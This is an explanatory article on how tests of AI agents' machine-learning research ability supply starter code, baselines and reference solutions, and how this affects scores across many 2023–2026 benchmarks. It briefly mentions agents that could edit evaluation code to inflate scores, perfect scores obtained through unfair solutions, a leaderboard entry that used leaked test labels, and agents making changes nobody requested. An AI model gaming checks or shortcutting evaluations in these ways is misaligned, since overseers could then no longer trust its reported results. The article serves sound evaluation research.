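# Starter code, baselines and reference solutions in tests of AI research ability

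## What an optimization task gives the agent and how it is scored

An AI agent is a language model joined to a harness, the software that lets the model run commands, edit files and keep a history of what it has tried. Since 2023 researchers have published a growing number of tests of whether such agents can do machine learning research, and many of these tests consist of optimization tasks, in which the agent tries to improve a number. The agent usually starts from a working program, for example one that trains a small language model, and tries to shorten the training time or lower the validation loss (the trained model's error on data kept out of its training). A submission can be slightly better than the original program or many times better, so whoever runs the test has to decide what a given amount of improvement means.

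Scoring an optimization task is hard because the size of an improvement doesn't show how difficult it was to find. An agent may need only an hour of routine work to make a carelessly written program five times faster, while a five percent speedup of a well-tuned program may come from something specialists had missed. The score depends on the quality of the starting code, the result the designer chose as the threshold, and the expert solution, if there is one, that marks the top of the scale.

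### The parts of a task

In an invented example, a designer gives an agent a script that trains a small language model to a fixed validation loss in 600 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), and asks it to reach the same loss in less time. An expert has already written a version that takes 300 seconds, which the designer keeps hidden from the agent. The agent has one working day, the training data, and the same GPU on which the designer timed both scripts. A separate program, the evaluator, then runs the agent's submission, checks that the model still reaches the required loss, and records the time. Without that check, an agent could get a fast time by stopping the training after ten seconds.

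Real tests differ in every one of these pieces. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a task description, a complete research repository, a list of files it might want to change, and some protected code it may not change. The evaluation code is protected because an agent that could edit it could raise the measured accuracy without improving the model. *MLS-Bench* (2026) restricts the agent more. Its prompt marks files as read-only or as editable between two line numbers, sets a time limit for each command, and caps the total number of actions and tests separately. A run that goes over its time limit does not count.

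How a benchmark counts an agent's budget can favor one style of work over another. In *MLS-Bench*, every edit, undo and web search uses up an action. *FML-bench* (2026), a later study with the same name as the Zou benchmark, counts a step only when the agent runs the validation command, so the agent can deliberate for as long as it likes between runs. An agent that works in many small edits would probably do worse under the MLS-Bench count, for reasons that have little to do with its research ability.

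The two FML-bench papers also differ in how they use held-out test data. Zou and colleagues define performance as the best test result the agent achieves in any iteration. In the later *FML-bench* study, the agent sees only validation results, and the framework then runs the version that did best on validation once on the test data. The later procedure is sounder because when the scorer keeps the best of a hundred test results, part of the apparent gain is luck.

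Hardware matters most when the result is a time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the company's tests of those models, corrects earlier measurements of how much Anthropic's models could speed up a training program. Anthropic had not fixed the type of processor, so each run used whichever of several processors the virtual machine happened to receive, and the measured speedups varied accordingly. When Anthropic repeated the test on one fixed configuration, one model's average speedup rose by 59 percent and another's barely changed.

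### Starter code, baseline and reference solution

Starter code is the code the agent starts with, which can be anything from a bare skeleton to a complete working system. The baseline is the result a submission must beat to count as an improvement. A reference solution is a known good solution, usually written by human experts, that marks a high point on the score scale and is hidden from the agent. In the toy task, the 600-second script is the starter code and also supplies the baseline, and the 300-second script is the reference solution.

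Speedup is the running time of the baseline divided by the running time of the submission. If the agent submits a script that takes 400 seconds, its speedup is 600/400 = 1.5, compared with 600/300 = 2 for the expert. Headroom is the gap between the starter code's result and the best attainable result. In the toy task it is at least 300 seconds, and it may well be more, because nobody has shown that the expert found the fastest version.

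The baseline can change while the starter code stays the same, even though one file often serves as both. Suppose the toy script uses PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and takes 600 seconds in eager mode, in which PyTorch runs the code one operation at a time. With torch.compile, a function that uses a compiler to optimize the code automatically, the same script takes 450 seconds. If the designer adopts 450 seconds as the baseline, the speedup of the 400-second submission falls to 1.125, and an agent that returns the original script, still in eager mode, gets 0.75. Designers face the same choice in tests on GPU kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one computation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. A kernel that is much faster than eager PyTorch may still be slower than torch.compile.

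The designer can also change the starter code without changing the baseline. If the agent receives a slower script that takes 1,200 seconds and the baseline remains 600, a 400-second submission still scores 1.5, even though the agent has cut the running time to a third. In a from-scratch task, the designer supplies no script, and the agent must write the core system itself, starting from an empty directory or a minimal skeleton. The baseline is still 600 seconds, but the agent has no baseline script to open.

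Zou and colleagues supply a working implementation of a classic method and ask the agent to beat it, so the starter code is also the baseline. They chose methods well below the theoretical optimum to leave room for improvement, and they report the agent's best raw result, not its distance from an expert solution. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (2026), a competition in designing algorithms for operations research, keeps the starter code and baselines separate. Its starter code is an example agent that asks a model for a program, tests it and requests fixes. The organizers get baselines by running this agent with several frontier models and submitting the results as any team would. A better model would therefore raise the baseline even if the starter code stayed the same.

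*AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes AIRS-Bench, a benchmark that provides no baseline code. The agent gets training data, test inputs and 24 hours on one GPU. The benchmark then converts the agent's raw result to a normalized score, which places it on a common scale between two fixed points. Zero is the worst score any agent obtained, so it depends on which agents were tested, and one is the best public result when the benchmark appeared.

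The name a paper gives a piece of code doesn't reliably show its role. The *MLS-Bench* prompt uses "reference implementation" for baseline code, which the agent may read. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses "human baseline" for mature, expert-built systems that the agent cannot see, which are reference solutions in the sense above. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check what each piece of code is for, whatever it is called.

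### Why companies run these tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats the possibility that AI systems could take over AI research as a risk. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives two reasons. Models that could do large amounts of AI research on their own might speed up progress so much that existing methods of assessing and limiting risk would become unworkable. Skill at AI research might also be an early sign of broad autonomy. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, therefore set capability thresholds. One was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Before a model reached it, Anthropic had to have a specified security standard in place, and it also promised a written case that it had identified and reduced the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. A higher threshold was the ability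 to dramatically accelerate AI progress.

To judge how near a model was to the researcher threshold, Anthropic built a suite of tasks in which the agent has to improve machine learning code. Anthropic describes one task in a single sentence: "Optimize a CPU-only small language model training implementation." (A CPU is a computer's ordinary processor.) Anthropic chose it because training code can be improved in many ways, with widely varying speedups, and because success would be directly relevant to the speed of language model training. To cross the threshold, a model's average speedup had to match the 4× speedup of an expert's reference solution. Claude Opus 4 fell short. The description does not cover how efficient the original implementation was, so a reader cannot tell how hard a 4× speedup was to achieve.

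Anthropic later answered part of this question by converting speedups into human working time. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 equates a 4× speedup on the training task with four to eight hours of human effort. On the same suite's kernel task, 4× represents about one hour and 200× about eight. The same speedup takes less work on the kernel task, presumably because its starter code has more easy gains in it. Hours are not proportional to speedup within a task either. The 2026 card for Mythos 5 puts a 300× speedup on the kernel task at 40 hours, so going from 200× to 300× takes about four times as much work as reaching 200×.

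These tests were meant to rule out a danger. If a model could not improve a small training program as much as an expert could in an afternoon, it could hardly do a researcher's whole job. But a model can succeed at every short, well-defined task and still be unable to choose a research question, notice that an experiment has gone wrong, or work with colleagues for weeks. By November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed the thresholds on most tasks in the suite, and Anthropic called the tests "saturated or close to saturated." Anthropic based its judgment of the model partly on a survey of 18 staff members, most of them heavy users of it, none of whom believed it could fully automate an entry-level research role.

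Anthropic has since changed both its threshold and the evidence it uses. By June 2026, the threshold would be met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation had dramatically accelerated the pace of AI progress. Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but one of the old automated tasks. Anthropic still published these results for comparison with earlier models, but no longer relied on them. It relied instead on its staff's daily experience with the model and on internal measures that showed no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. Anthropic did not run the automated tasks for the later Claude Mythos 5.1.

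Outside evaluators have had trouble finding a replacement. Anthropic reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from them. In a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the staff survey for its small sample and its framing. METR also noted that the report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including the internal research tasks. Most outsiders therefore cannot inspect the starter code behind the speedups.

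The disagreement has sharpened with newer models. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold for automated research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), citing a METR estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. A speedup on a fixed task cannot settle such a dispute, but it remains one of the few pieces of evidence that anyone with the task's code can reproduce.

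### From MLAgentBench to the suites of 2026

The basic design goes back at least to MLAgentBench, which appeared in 2023 with 13 machine learning tasks. According to *1GC-7RC* (2026), it measured whether agents could improve baselines by editing code, allowed them to use pretrained models, and set no strict limit on running time. Zou and colleagues add that most of its tasks were single-file scripts, far simpler than the code researchers usually work with. MLE-bench followed in 2024 with 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website for data science contests. It gave agents data but no baseline code, and scored them against the medal thresholds from the original contests.

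RE-Bench, also from 2024, set tasks closer to the work of AI companies. *1GC-7RC* describes it as a set of open-ended research tasks that require up to eight hours of compute, and Zhou and colleagues count it among the benchmarks that let agents make substantial design choices.

The 2026 suites differ in how much they give the agent to start with. In both FML-bench papers the agent works inside an established research repository, and in MLS-Bench it edits marked regions of existing files. Singularity-Bench instead starts agents from minimal code, and *1GC-7RC* has them train models from scratch in seven domains, with 40 to 120 minutes for each, so that the result depends on their knowledge of machine learning rather than their skill in reusing pretrained models. Zou and colleagues object to tests that supply only raw data, because an engineering mistake can make a sound research idea score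 poorly.

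## Choosing how much working code to supply

The 600-second training script in the toy task spares the agent from choosing a model, writing the code that loads the data and getting the pieces to run together. If the designer deletes some or all of the script, the agent has to do the missing work before it can improve anything, and its score also depends on how well it does that work.

### From a full repository to an empty directory

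The most code a designer can supply is a complete research repository that already trains a model and prints a result. The agent has to read code it didn't write, find the step that wastes time or the part of the method that performs badly, and change it without breaking the rest. It doesn't have to design the system or connect its parts, so a high score is no evidence that it could. A low score is fairly easy to interpret, because an agent that changes nothing still matches the baseline, so one that ends at the baseline has found no improvement.

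The designer can also keep the repository and cut pieces out of it. The surrounding code then shows the agent what a missing function receives and what it has to return. The score reflects how well the agent reads that code, writes something that fits, and debugs it. The agent doesn't have to search for a bottleneck, because the gaps mark where the work is, and the original programmers have already chosen the overall design. In most tests of this kind, the agent has to restore known behavior, so it either passes or fails. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is one exception. Its tasks remove a paper's own method from the repository and keep the baselines for the agent to beat.

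A minimal skeleton contains little more than file names and function signatures (the names, inputs and outputs of the functions), so that the evaluator can call whatever the agent writes. Singularity-Bench supplies this kind of minimal starting code. The agent has to design the components, integrate them and debug the result. It can look for a bottleneck only once something runs. Because it is then searching its own code, the score is almost no evidence of whether it can navigate other people's code.

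An agent given only a task description and an empty directory has to choose everything, including the libraries and the order of work. If it never gets a program to run, it scores zero, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether the idea was bad or a file path was wrong. A language model can also write a standard training program largely from memory, so starting from an empty directory tests the agent's ability to design something only if the standard program isn't good enough.

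### Removing functions one at a time

Comparing scores from different benchmarks reveals little about the effect of supplied code, because the tasks, time limits and harnesses differ too. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of code within one benchmark, AutoExperiment, which uses 85 functions from the code of four machine learning papers. In each task, the agent gets the paper, the code with n of these functions deleted, and the command that runs the experiment. It writes the missing functions and runs the experiment in an isolated environment, and it succeeds if its results fall within 5 percent of the original ones. With nothing deleted, the task would be plain reproduction. As n grows, the task gets closer to rebuilding the experiment from the paper.

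Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, succeeded in 36.5 percent of tasks with one function deleted (n = 1) and in 9.6 percent with two. By n = 5 most models were near zero, so the whole steep fall happens while the agent still has most of the code. The four repositories contributed 23, 33, 14 and 15 candidate functions, so deleting five removes between 15 and 36 percent of the candidates and leaves the rest of the repository in place.

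The paper's text became more useful to agents as more code was removed, as one would expect. An agent can infer much of what a single missing function has to do from the code that calls it, but when several related functions are missing, a detail such as the exact form of a loss function may survive only in the paper. The more code a designer removes, the more the test also measures whether the agent can turn a written description of a method into a program.

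Kim and colleagues also found that agents able to run their code and react to the errors could outperform agents in an "agentless" harness, which takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps. Miao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *RECODE-H*, report a similar effect on research code, where detailed feedback raised GPT-5's recall from 29.4 to 71.6 percent. The pass rate at a given n therefore depends partly on the harness. Kim and colleagues also found a significant gap between the chance that one attempt succeeds and the chance that at least one of five does. An agent that succeeds once in five tries can evidently write the code, but it may not be able to identify which version is right. In an optimization task it often could, by running the validation command and comparing the results.

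### How much of the fall is compounding

AutoExperiment counts a task as a success only if everything in it works, so the pass rate has to fall as n, the number of functions removed, rises, even if the agent writes each function as well as before. The lower pass rates therefore don't establish that agents get worse at writing a function when they can see less of the code around it.

If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets any one function right 36.5 percent of the time and its errors in different functions are independent, it will get two functions right in 0.365² of tasks, or about 13 percent. The observed rate was 9.6 percent, which corresponds to a success rate of 31 percent per function. The missing context may therefore have lowered the success rate per function from 36.5 to 31 percent, but this is doubtful because the gap between the predicted 13 percent and the observed 9.6 percent is no larger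 than the prediction's standard error. With 85 functions, the standard error is about five percentage points for the 36.5 percent and nearly four for the predicted 13 percent. At n = 5, independent errors would give a score of 0.365⁵, or 0.6 percent, so a score near zero is to be expected.

Deleting more functions also adds test cases, all of which have to pass. The average task has 6.08 test cases at n = 1 and 11.55 at n = 5. If test cases were independent, a pass rate of 36.5 percent at n = 1 would mean that each one passes about 85 percent of the time, and all 11.55 would pass in about 15 percent of tasks. The added test cases could therefore explain at most a fall from 36.5 to about 15 percent, and they probably explain much less, since test cases that run the same code tend to pass or fail together. Most of the fall must come from the number of functions the agent has to get right.

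The mix of tasks may also change with n. The repository with 33 functions supplies 39 percent of the tasks at n = 1, but 54 percent of all possible pairs and 86 percent of all possible sets of five, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of functions. If Kim and colleagues drew their tasks evenly from the possible combinations, the result at n = 5 mostly reflects one paper's code. A designer could avoid both problems by using the same number of tasks from each repository and testing each of the agent's functions separately, with the original versions of the others restored.

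*EXP-Bench* (Kon et al., 2026) reports an even more extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring. Leading agents scored 20 to 35 percent on individual aspects of an experiment, such as the design or the correctness of the implementation, but 0.5 percent on complete, executable experiments. Three to five independent requirements, each met 20 to 35 percent of the time, would be enough to produce a score that low.

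Compounding also makes old pass rates a poor guide to newer models. An agent that wrote each function correctly 90 percent of the time would pass 59 percent of tasks at n = 5, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's per-function rate implies a pass rate below one percent. The AutoExperiment figures are for models from early 2025, so the near-zero scores may no longer hold.

### Features built inside a repository and from scratch

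A second comparison, with models from late 2025, comes from ordinary software development. For *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 200 tasks from 24 open-source Python repositories, removing one feature from a repository for each task. To find a feature's code, they ran the repository's tests and recorded which functions each test called. They deleted the functions that only the feature's tests used and kept those that other tests also needed. They then checked that the feature's tests failed and the other tests still passed. In the easier setting, the agent rebuilds the feature in the remaining repository, where the original solution averages 790 lines across about 16 files. In the harder setting, the agent sees none of the repository and works from a description of the interface.

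Claude Opus 4.5, running in the OpenHands harness, completed 11.4 percent of tasks inside a repository and 5.9 percent from scratch. GPT-5.1-Codex completed 13.9 percent and 5.9 percent. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues conclude that losing the surrounding code makes a task substantially more difficult, but their data can't support so strong a conclusion. The percentages imply 166 tasks inside a repository and only 34 from scratch, so 5.9 percent is two tasks. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better from scratch than inside a repository. The share of individual tests passed is less sensitive to luck, and it also moved in different directions for different models. When working from scratch, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex passed a smaller share, while the three weaker models passed a larger one.

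Surrounding code may help only an agent that reads it. When Zhou, Zhang and colleagues examined the failures of Claude Opus 4.5, the most common error was using a name that the program didn't define, typically in features that spanned several files. The model also tended to guess how a component in another file worked instead of opening the file. An agent that starts from scratch is less exposed to such mistakes because its code has to fit with less existing code.

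The supplied code made much less difference than the supplied tests. On a subset of 30 tasks, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues let the agents see the tests that would judge their work. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 10 to 60 percent, and GPT-5.1-Codex's from 20 to 63 percent. Removing the function signatures instead lowered the rates to 3.3 and 16.7 percent. Measuring the effect of starter code therefore requires keeping constant what the agent can learn about its own mistakes. If a test with starter code includes a working validation command and a from-scratch test does not, the difference in scores will combine the two effects.

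### Supplying a baseline so that agents can work on methods

*FML-bench* gives agents full repositories, and a low coding barrier is one of its stated goals. In the February 2026 version, one of the eight tasks starts from MoCo, a well-known method for training an image model without labels, on a standard set of small images. The agent has to change the training algorithm so that a simple classifier does better on the features the model has learned. The repository already loads the images, trains the model and runs the classifier. Zou and colleagues want the agent to focus on algorithms and architectures, and they point out that researchers also usually build on established code.

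Supplying code makes coding less difficult for agents but does not remove the difficulty. The larger May 2026 version of *FML-bench* tested six agents, all using GPT-5.4, on 18 tasks, with three runs of 100 steps per agent on each task. Depending on the agent, between 11 and 27 percent of steps produced no valid result because the code crashed, timed out or violated a condition of the task. On a task built on Opacus, a library for training models with privacy guarantees, three of the six agents never beat the baseline.

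The results also show what kind of work succeeds when agents start with a complete repository. Autoresearch, the simplest of the six agents, makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the validation result improves. Its mean improvement was 0.192, on a scale where 1 is the full theoretical range of a task's metric. The most elaborate agent, version 2 of The AI Scientist, explores a branching tree of alternatives in several stages and scored 0.193. Zou and colleagues attribute the near-tie to how often small edits help. When they split the tasks and compared seven agents, Autoresearch ranked first on tasks where small edits often help and sixth on the others. The seventh agent, their own AdaptiveSearch, works like Autoresearch until it stops making progress, then pursues several branches at once. It scored 0.208. They split the tasks after seeing the results, so their explanation is plausible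 but still needs to be tested on new tasks.

Agents that moved further from the supplied code tended to improve more, but the rank correlation between an agent's greatest distance from the original code and its final improvement was only 0.115. The correlation should be stronger if the supplied code were holding agents back. For the February version of the benchmark, the team reported that agents which tried more varied changes improved more on several tasks. In the May version, the same measure of variety had no statistically significant association with improvement. The May experiment deserves more weight because all its agents used the same model and the same code editor.

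A later agent, a version of AIDE, has scored above all six. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports its results. However, the differences between the leading agents are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, and the comparison leaves out AdaptiveSearch.

### Withholding the baseline to test the whole process

Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) supply no starting solution in *AIRS-Bench*. In each of its 20 tasks, which come from 17 machine learning papers, the agent must write code that trains a model and predicts the answers for a test set. They left out starting solutions because they want an unbiased evaluation and original research. An agent that receives a working program may never consider a different approach. They also want the agent to carry a project through from the idea to the analysis of results, which takes a longer series of decisions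 than editing a program that already runs.

The directory is nearly empty, but the agent can read the evaluation script and use pretrained models from the public repository Hugging Face. The models that Lupidi and colleagues stored locally all date from 2021 or earlier. The agent isn't told the method or score of the best published result.

Only about 55 percent of the submissions were valid, which supports the worry about coding barriers. The share ranged from 6 to 91 percent across the 14 combinations of model and harness. Lupidi and colleagues give a failed run a normalized score of zero, so an agent's average depends on both how often it produces a valid solution and how good those solutions are. For example, GPT-4o, in a harness that works through one line of reasoning, and Devstral, in a harness that searches among many candidate programs, both averaged 0.18. But GPT-4o submitted a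 valid solution in 80 percent of runs and Devstral in 50 percent. Leaving aside differences between tasks, the valid solutions must have averaged about 0.23 for GPT-4o and 0.36 for Devstral. The equal averages therefore conceal GPT-4o's greater reliability and the higher quality of Devstral's valid solutions. Benchmarks that withhold code should report the rate of valid submissions separately from the scores, as Lupidi and colleagues do.

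Agents beat the best published result on four of the 20 tasks, but in only 1.58 percent of cases overall. The models in these runs, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, were already old when the benchmark appeared in February 2026. A month later, *AIRA_2* (2026) reported much stronger results from a newer agent. On the code generation task, it averaged 0.231, compared with the best published score of 0.187, and beat the published score in all three runs. On a task that requires working out what a pronoun refers to, it beat the published 0.962 in all four runs, and at least one run got everything right. That perfect score calls for caution, because *AIRA_2* warns that a perfect score on these tasks usually comes from an unfair solution. An agent that writes its whole program has more places to take a shortcut than one that may edit only a few files, so the designer has more to check.

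Whether to withhold the baseline thus depends partly on how capable the agents are. When agents fail to submit anything in nearly half of their runs, a from-scratch score largely measures basic engineering, and Zou and colleagues are right that it can hide a good idea. Their objection is much weaker once nearly every run produces a working program.

### Asking for a specified extension

In *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the agent gets a complete codebase and has to implement a new experiment rather than improve a score. Experts devised one experiment for each of 12 research papers, and nobody had published any of them as a change to that paper's code. One of the papers studies whether language models can learn the meaning of an invented word from a definition. In the extension, the agent has to replace the invented words with existing English words, both common and rare,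 in the right grammatical form, and rerun the experiment. The agent's results must match those of the expert's implementation exactly, or fall within two standard deviations of that implementation's average over five runs.

This design has two advantages over removing code from a repository. First, the solution has never been online. If a designer deletes a function from a public repository, the model may have already seen it in training, and blocking the original's web addresses, as FeatureBench does, doesn't solve that. Second, the task is realistic, since much research extends earlier work. The drawback is that the agent no longer chooses what to try. Edwards and colleagues concede that their instructions are clearer and more complete than what a doctoral student would get from an adviser, because an automatic check needs a definite target. A cleverer method than the expert's would gain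 the agent nothing and might even count as a failure.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose AutoExperiment scores are given above, succeeded in 27 percent of its runs in OpenHands. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 33 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5, which Edwards and colleagues added later, reached 42 percent. None of these agents could run Python code, so they had to write the extension without testing it. Debugging improved results in AutoExperiment, so the same models would probably score higher in a normal working environment.

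Hints show which part of the work is hard. When Edwards and colleagues told the agent where to look, for example which file to edit, the success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 42 to 62 percent, so finding the right place in a working codebase was evidently a large part of the difficulty. When they added step-by-step instructions, the rate was only 50 percent. More help can hurt if it commits the agent to an approach that it handles badly. On one task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded every time without hints, when it wrote its own helper function, and failed every time with the detailed hints, because these called for an existing function that it couldn't use correctly. Starter code can plausibly have the same effect if an agent builds on supplied components that it should have replaced.

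The other clear influence on success was the amount of code the agent had to write. Edwards and colleagues found that tasks were significantly harder when the expert's solution changed more lines, but that the number of files in the codebase made no significant difference. They had only 12 tasks, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of codebase size. The finding about changed lines is more secure because Zhou, Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern across their 200 tasks.

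A working codebase also makes some errors harder to notice. In RExBench, 18 percent of the runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 35 percent of those with Claude 4 Sonnet produced code that ran without an error but gave wrong results. Edwards and colleagues infer that these silent errors become more common as models improve, although the share fell to 28 percent with Claude Opus 4.5. Many of the hardest errors to trace came from changes that nobody had requested, such as additional error handling or an altered prompt, and an agent that starts in an empty directory has no working experiment to damage in this way.

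## Testing whether agents improve code better than they build it

If agents are better at improving a working program than at building one, their scores on optimization tasks overstate what they could do without the supplied code. The closest published claim is in *MLS-Bench*, which compared a prompt asking for scientific innovation with one asking for engineering optimization. The agents, especially those with weaker models, did better when they adjusted settings, used familiar techniques or refined working code than when they had to invent a method and show that it held up. But inventing a method, which is also the subject of AI4AI-Bench, is a different skill from building a system, since a programmer can build a good web server without any new ideas.

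*Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026) says that coding agents write code quickly and cheaply but lack "architectural taste." Its agents therefore work only on existing systems that people designed. The claim explains this design choice, but evidence for it has to come from benchmarks that include both building and improving code.

### Benchmarks with both kinds of task

*Φ-Bench* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 85 tasks from the software that trains and runs language models. In 20 of the tasks, the agent makes a specified change, usually a new feature, across several files of a repository. In another 10, it receives a workload and must work out which part of the system is slow and make the whole system faster. Seven of the eight models scored higher on whole-system optimization than on the multi-file tasks. Claude Opus 5, the best model, scored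 62.9 percent on optimization and 21.6 percent on the multi-file tasks. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the weakest model, which scored 2.0 percent on optimization and 11.5 percent on the multi-file tasks.

These percentages measure different things. A new feature gets full marks if every test passes and nothing otherwise. A speedup can get partial credit, and the agent can submit up to 16 versions and keep the best. But a speedup scores nothing until it beats the reference solution's, so 62.9 percent is a strong result. The multi-file group also includes some tasks that require only a speedup, and the agent starts from an existing repository in both groups.

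*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) does include tasks that start from an empty workspace. In each of its 25 tasks, a coding agent has to produce another agent, such as one that translates scientific documents. The best coding agents averaged 19.1 points out of 100 on the ten tasks that start from nothing and 31.6 on the ten that add a capability to an existing product. This fits the claim that agents improve code better than they build it, but the two groups consist of different tasks, and a different language model graded each group.

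On the five optimization tasks in *AgentSWE*, no coding agent closed more than 5 percent, on average, of the gap between the supplied agent's score and 100, and only 13 of 25 runs beat the supplied agent. These results seem to contradict the claim, but the scale starts at the supplied agent's score. If the supplied agent scores 50 and a coding agent raises that to 52.5, the coding agent has closed 5 percent of the gap, although the agent it delivers would score 52.5 on a scale that starts at zero.

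Other studies find that improving code can be hard and building it fairly easy. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) asked agents to speed up working systems that its designers had deliberately slowed down. Only 44 percent of attempts produced a valid improvement, and agents often fixed a minor inefficiency while missing the main one. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build complete repositories from a requirements document and an empty workspace. The best of 18 combinations of model and harness passed every acceptance test on 15 of the 17 tasks.

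In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), agents scored lower when they adapted old codebases than when they built new projects. *EvoCode-Bench* does not attribute this difference to the starting code, because the kind of work also changed. The same caution applies to Φ-Bench and AgentSWE.

*Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) also tests agents on building repositories from scratch. Average scores fell about tenfold from the smallest repositories to the largest. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, the Claude Code harness scored 0.317, and a system that reuses ready-made pieces of code scored 0.495. The model, tasks and grading were the same for both, so this comparison is better evidence that existing code helps, although the two systems differ in other ways.

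### PaperBench and MLE-bench

Early scores on tests without a starting solution were low. PaperBench, from 2025, has an agent replicate a machine learning paper by writing the entire codebase. The evaluator runs the code, and a language model grades the replication against a detailed rubric. The best agent in the original study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 21.0 percent. On a subset of the papers, models did not outperform people with doctoral training in machine learning.

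Newer models replicate much more of a paper, but seldom all of it. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers several scientific disciplines, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59.1 percent but passed a 90 percent threshold on only 13 of 93 tasks. The papers and rubrics differ from those of PaperBench, so the rise from 21 to 59 percent is only a rough sign of progress. GPT-6 Astra scored lowest on validation, at 52.8 percent, compared with 72.7 for modeling and 69.4 for execution, so writing a program that runs was probably not its main weakness.

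MLE-bench, the set of 75 Kaggle competitions without baseline code, has a longer record. The best agent tested in *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) won at least a bronze medal in 16.9 percent of competitions. By February 2026, the highest figure on the *MLE-bench* leaderboard was 77.8 percent, but that agent's developers had noted that it used leaked test labels. The two best entries without such a note, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, each won medals in 61.3 percent. Both relied mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, so an agent with one of today's models would presumably do better.

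The harness has a large effect on these results. With GPT-4o, three harnesses won medals in 1.6, 4.9 and 8.6 percent of competitions. A standard run lasts 24 hours, so an agent that has a valid program after one hour can spend the other 23 improving it. The MLE-bench medal rate therefore reflects both the ability to write a first solution and the ability to optimize it, and does not show how much each contributed.

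Agents of that period were often poor at improving supplied code as well. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, which introduced RE-Bench, found that most agent solutions scored close to zero, meaning that they did not improve on the solution METR supplied. However, both o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat all nine human experts on a task to optimize a GPU kernel. The low early scores on PaperBench and MLE-bench therefore don't suggest that agents were especially bad at building code.

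### Singularity-Bench

The most demanding test of building so far is Singularity-Bench, which Zhou and colleagues published in November 2026. Its six tasks cover the main stages in developing an AI agent. The agent being tested starts with a small amount of code, has no internet access, and must finish within 4 to 12 hours. Zhou and colleagues compare the agent's system with a mature human-built one on identical hardware, from one to 16 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. The human-built systems include Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training large language models, and SGLang, an open-source inference engine, which runs a trained model and answers requests.

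| Task | Supplied at the start | Hours | Human system | Human score | Opus 5.5 score | Agents that beat the human system (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training: train a language model | nanoGPT, a small training codebase | 12 | OLMo 2 recipe in Megatron-LM | 14.17 (lower is better) | 12.77 | 4 |
| Mid-training: prepare a model for reinforcement learning | Megatron-LM and a large collection of text | 12 | PRISM data mixture in Megatron-LM | 0.175 | 0.319 | 3 |
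| Post-training: train a coding agent by reinforcement learning | Minimal training framework | 12 | Miles | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0 |
| Inference: run a model with 320 billion parameters | Naive server | 12 | SGLang | $8.18 | $11.52 | 2 |
| Harness: build a harness for coding agents | Python's standard library and a scaffold | 6 | Claude Code | 0.438 | 0.468 | 1 |
| Cluster: share 16 GPUs among 28 models | Naive policy and an interface to vLLM | 4 | Dynamo with KAI Scheduler | 0.460 | 0.510 | 2 |

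The pre-training score is perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts unseen text. The inference score is the simulated income per GPU-hour from answering recorded requests at fixed prices. Reinforcement learning, which appears in two of the tasks, trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

Claude Opus 5.5, working in Claude Code, beat the human system on five tasks and roughly matched it on post-training, where the model it trained and the Miles-trained model each solved 18 problems that the other missed. The average ratio of Opus 5.5's scores to the human scores, which Zhou and colleagues call the Singularity-Index, was 1.25. The other ten agents averaged 0.60, and the best of them, GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, reached 0.97.

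Opus 5.5's five wins vary in strength. More than half of its margin over the human level comes from the mid-training task, and it averages about 1.14 on the other five. It narrowly won the harness task, by about half the 0.067 points that one bug fix is worth. Its harness solved three of six bug-fixing runs, compared with two for Claude Code, but did worse on GPU kernels.

Each agent also had only one scored run per task, since a full evaluation takes about 350 GPU-hours per agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated the inference task with Opus 5.5 at four lower levels of reasoning effort, and it beat SGLang in two of those runs. In the other two, it stopped after 3.8 and 7.2 hours, despite instructions to use all 12. There is good evidence that Opus 5.5 can build systems at or above the level of these human baselines, at least on tasks of this size, but it is much less certain how reliably it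 does so.

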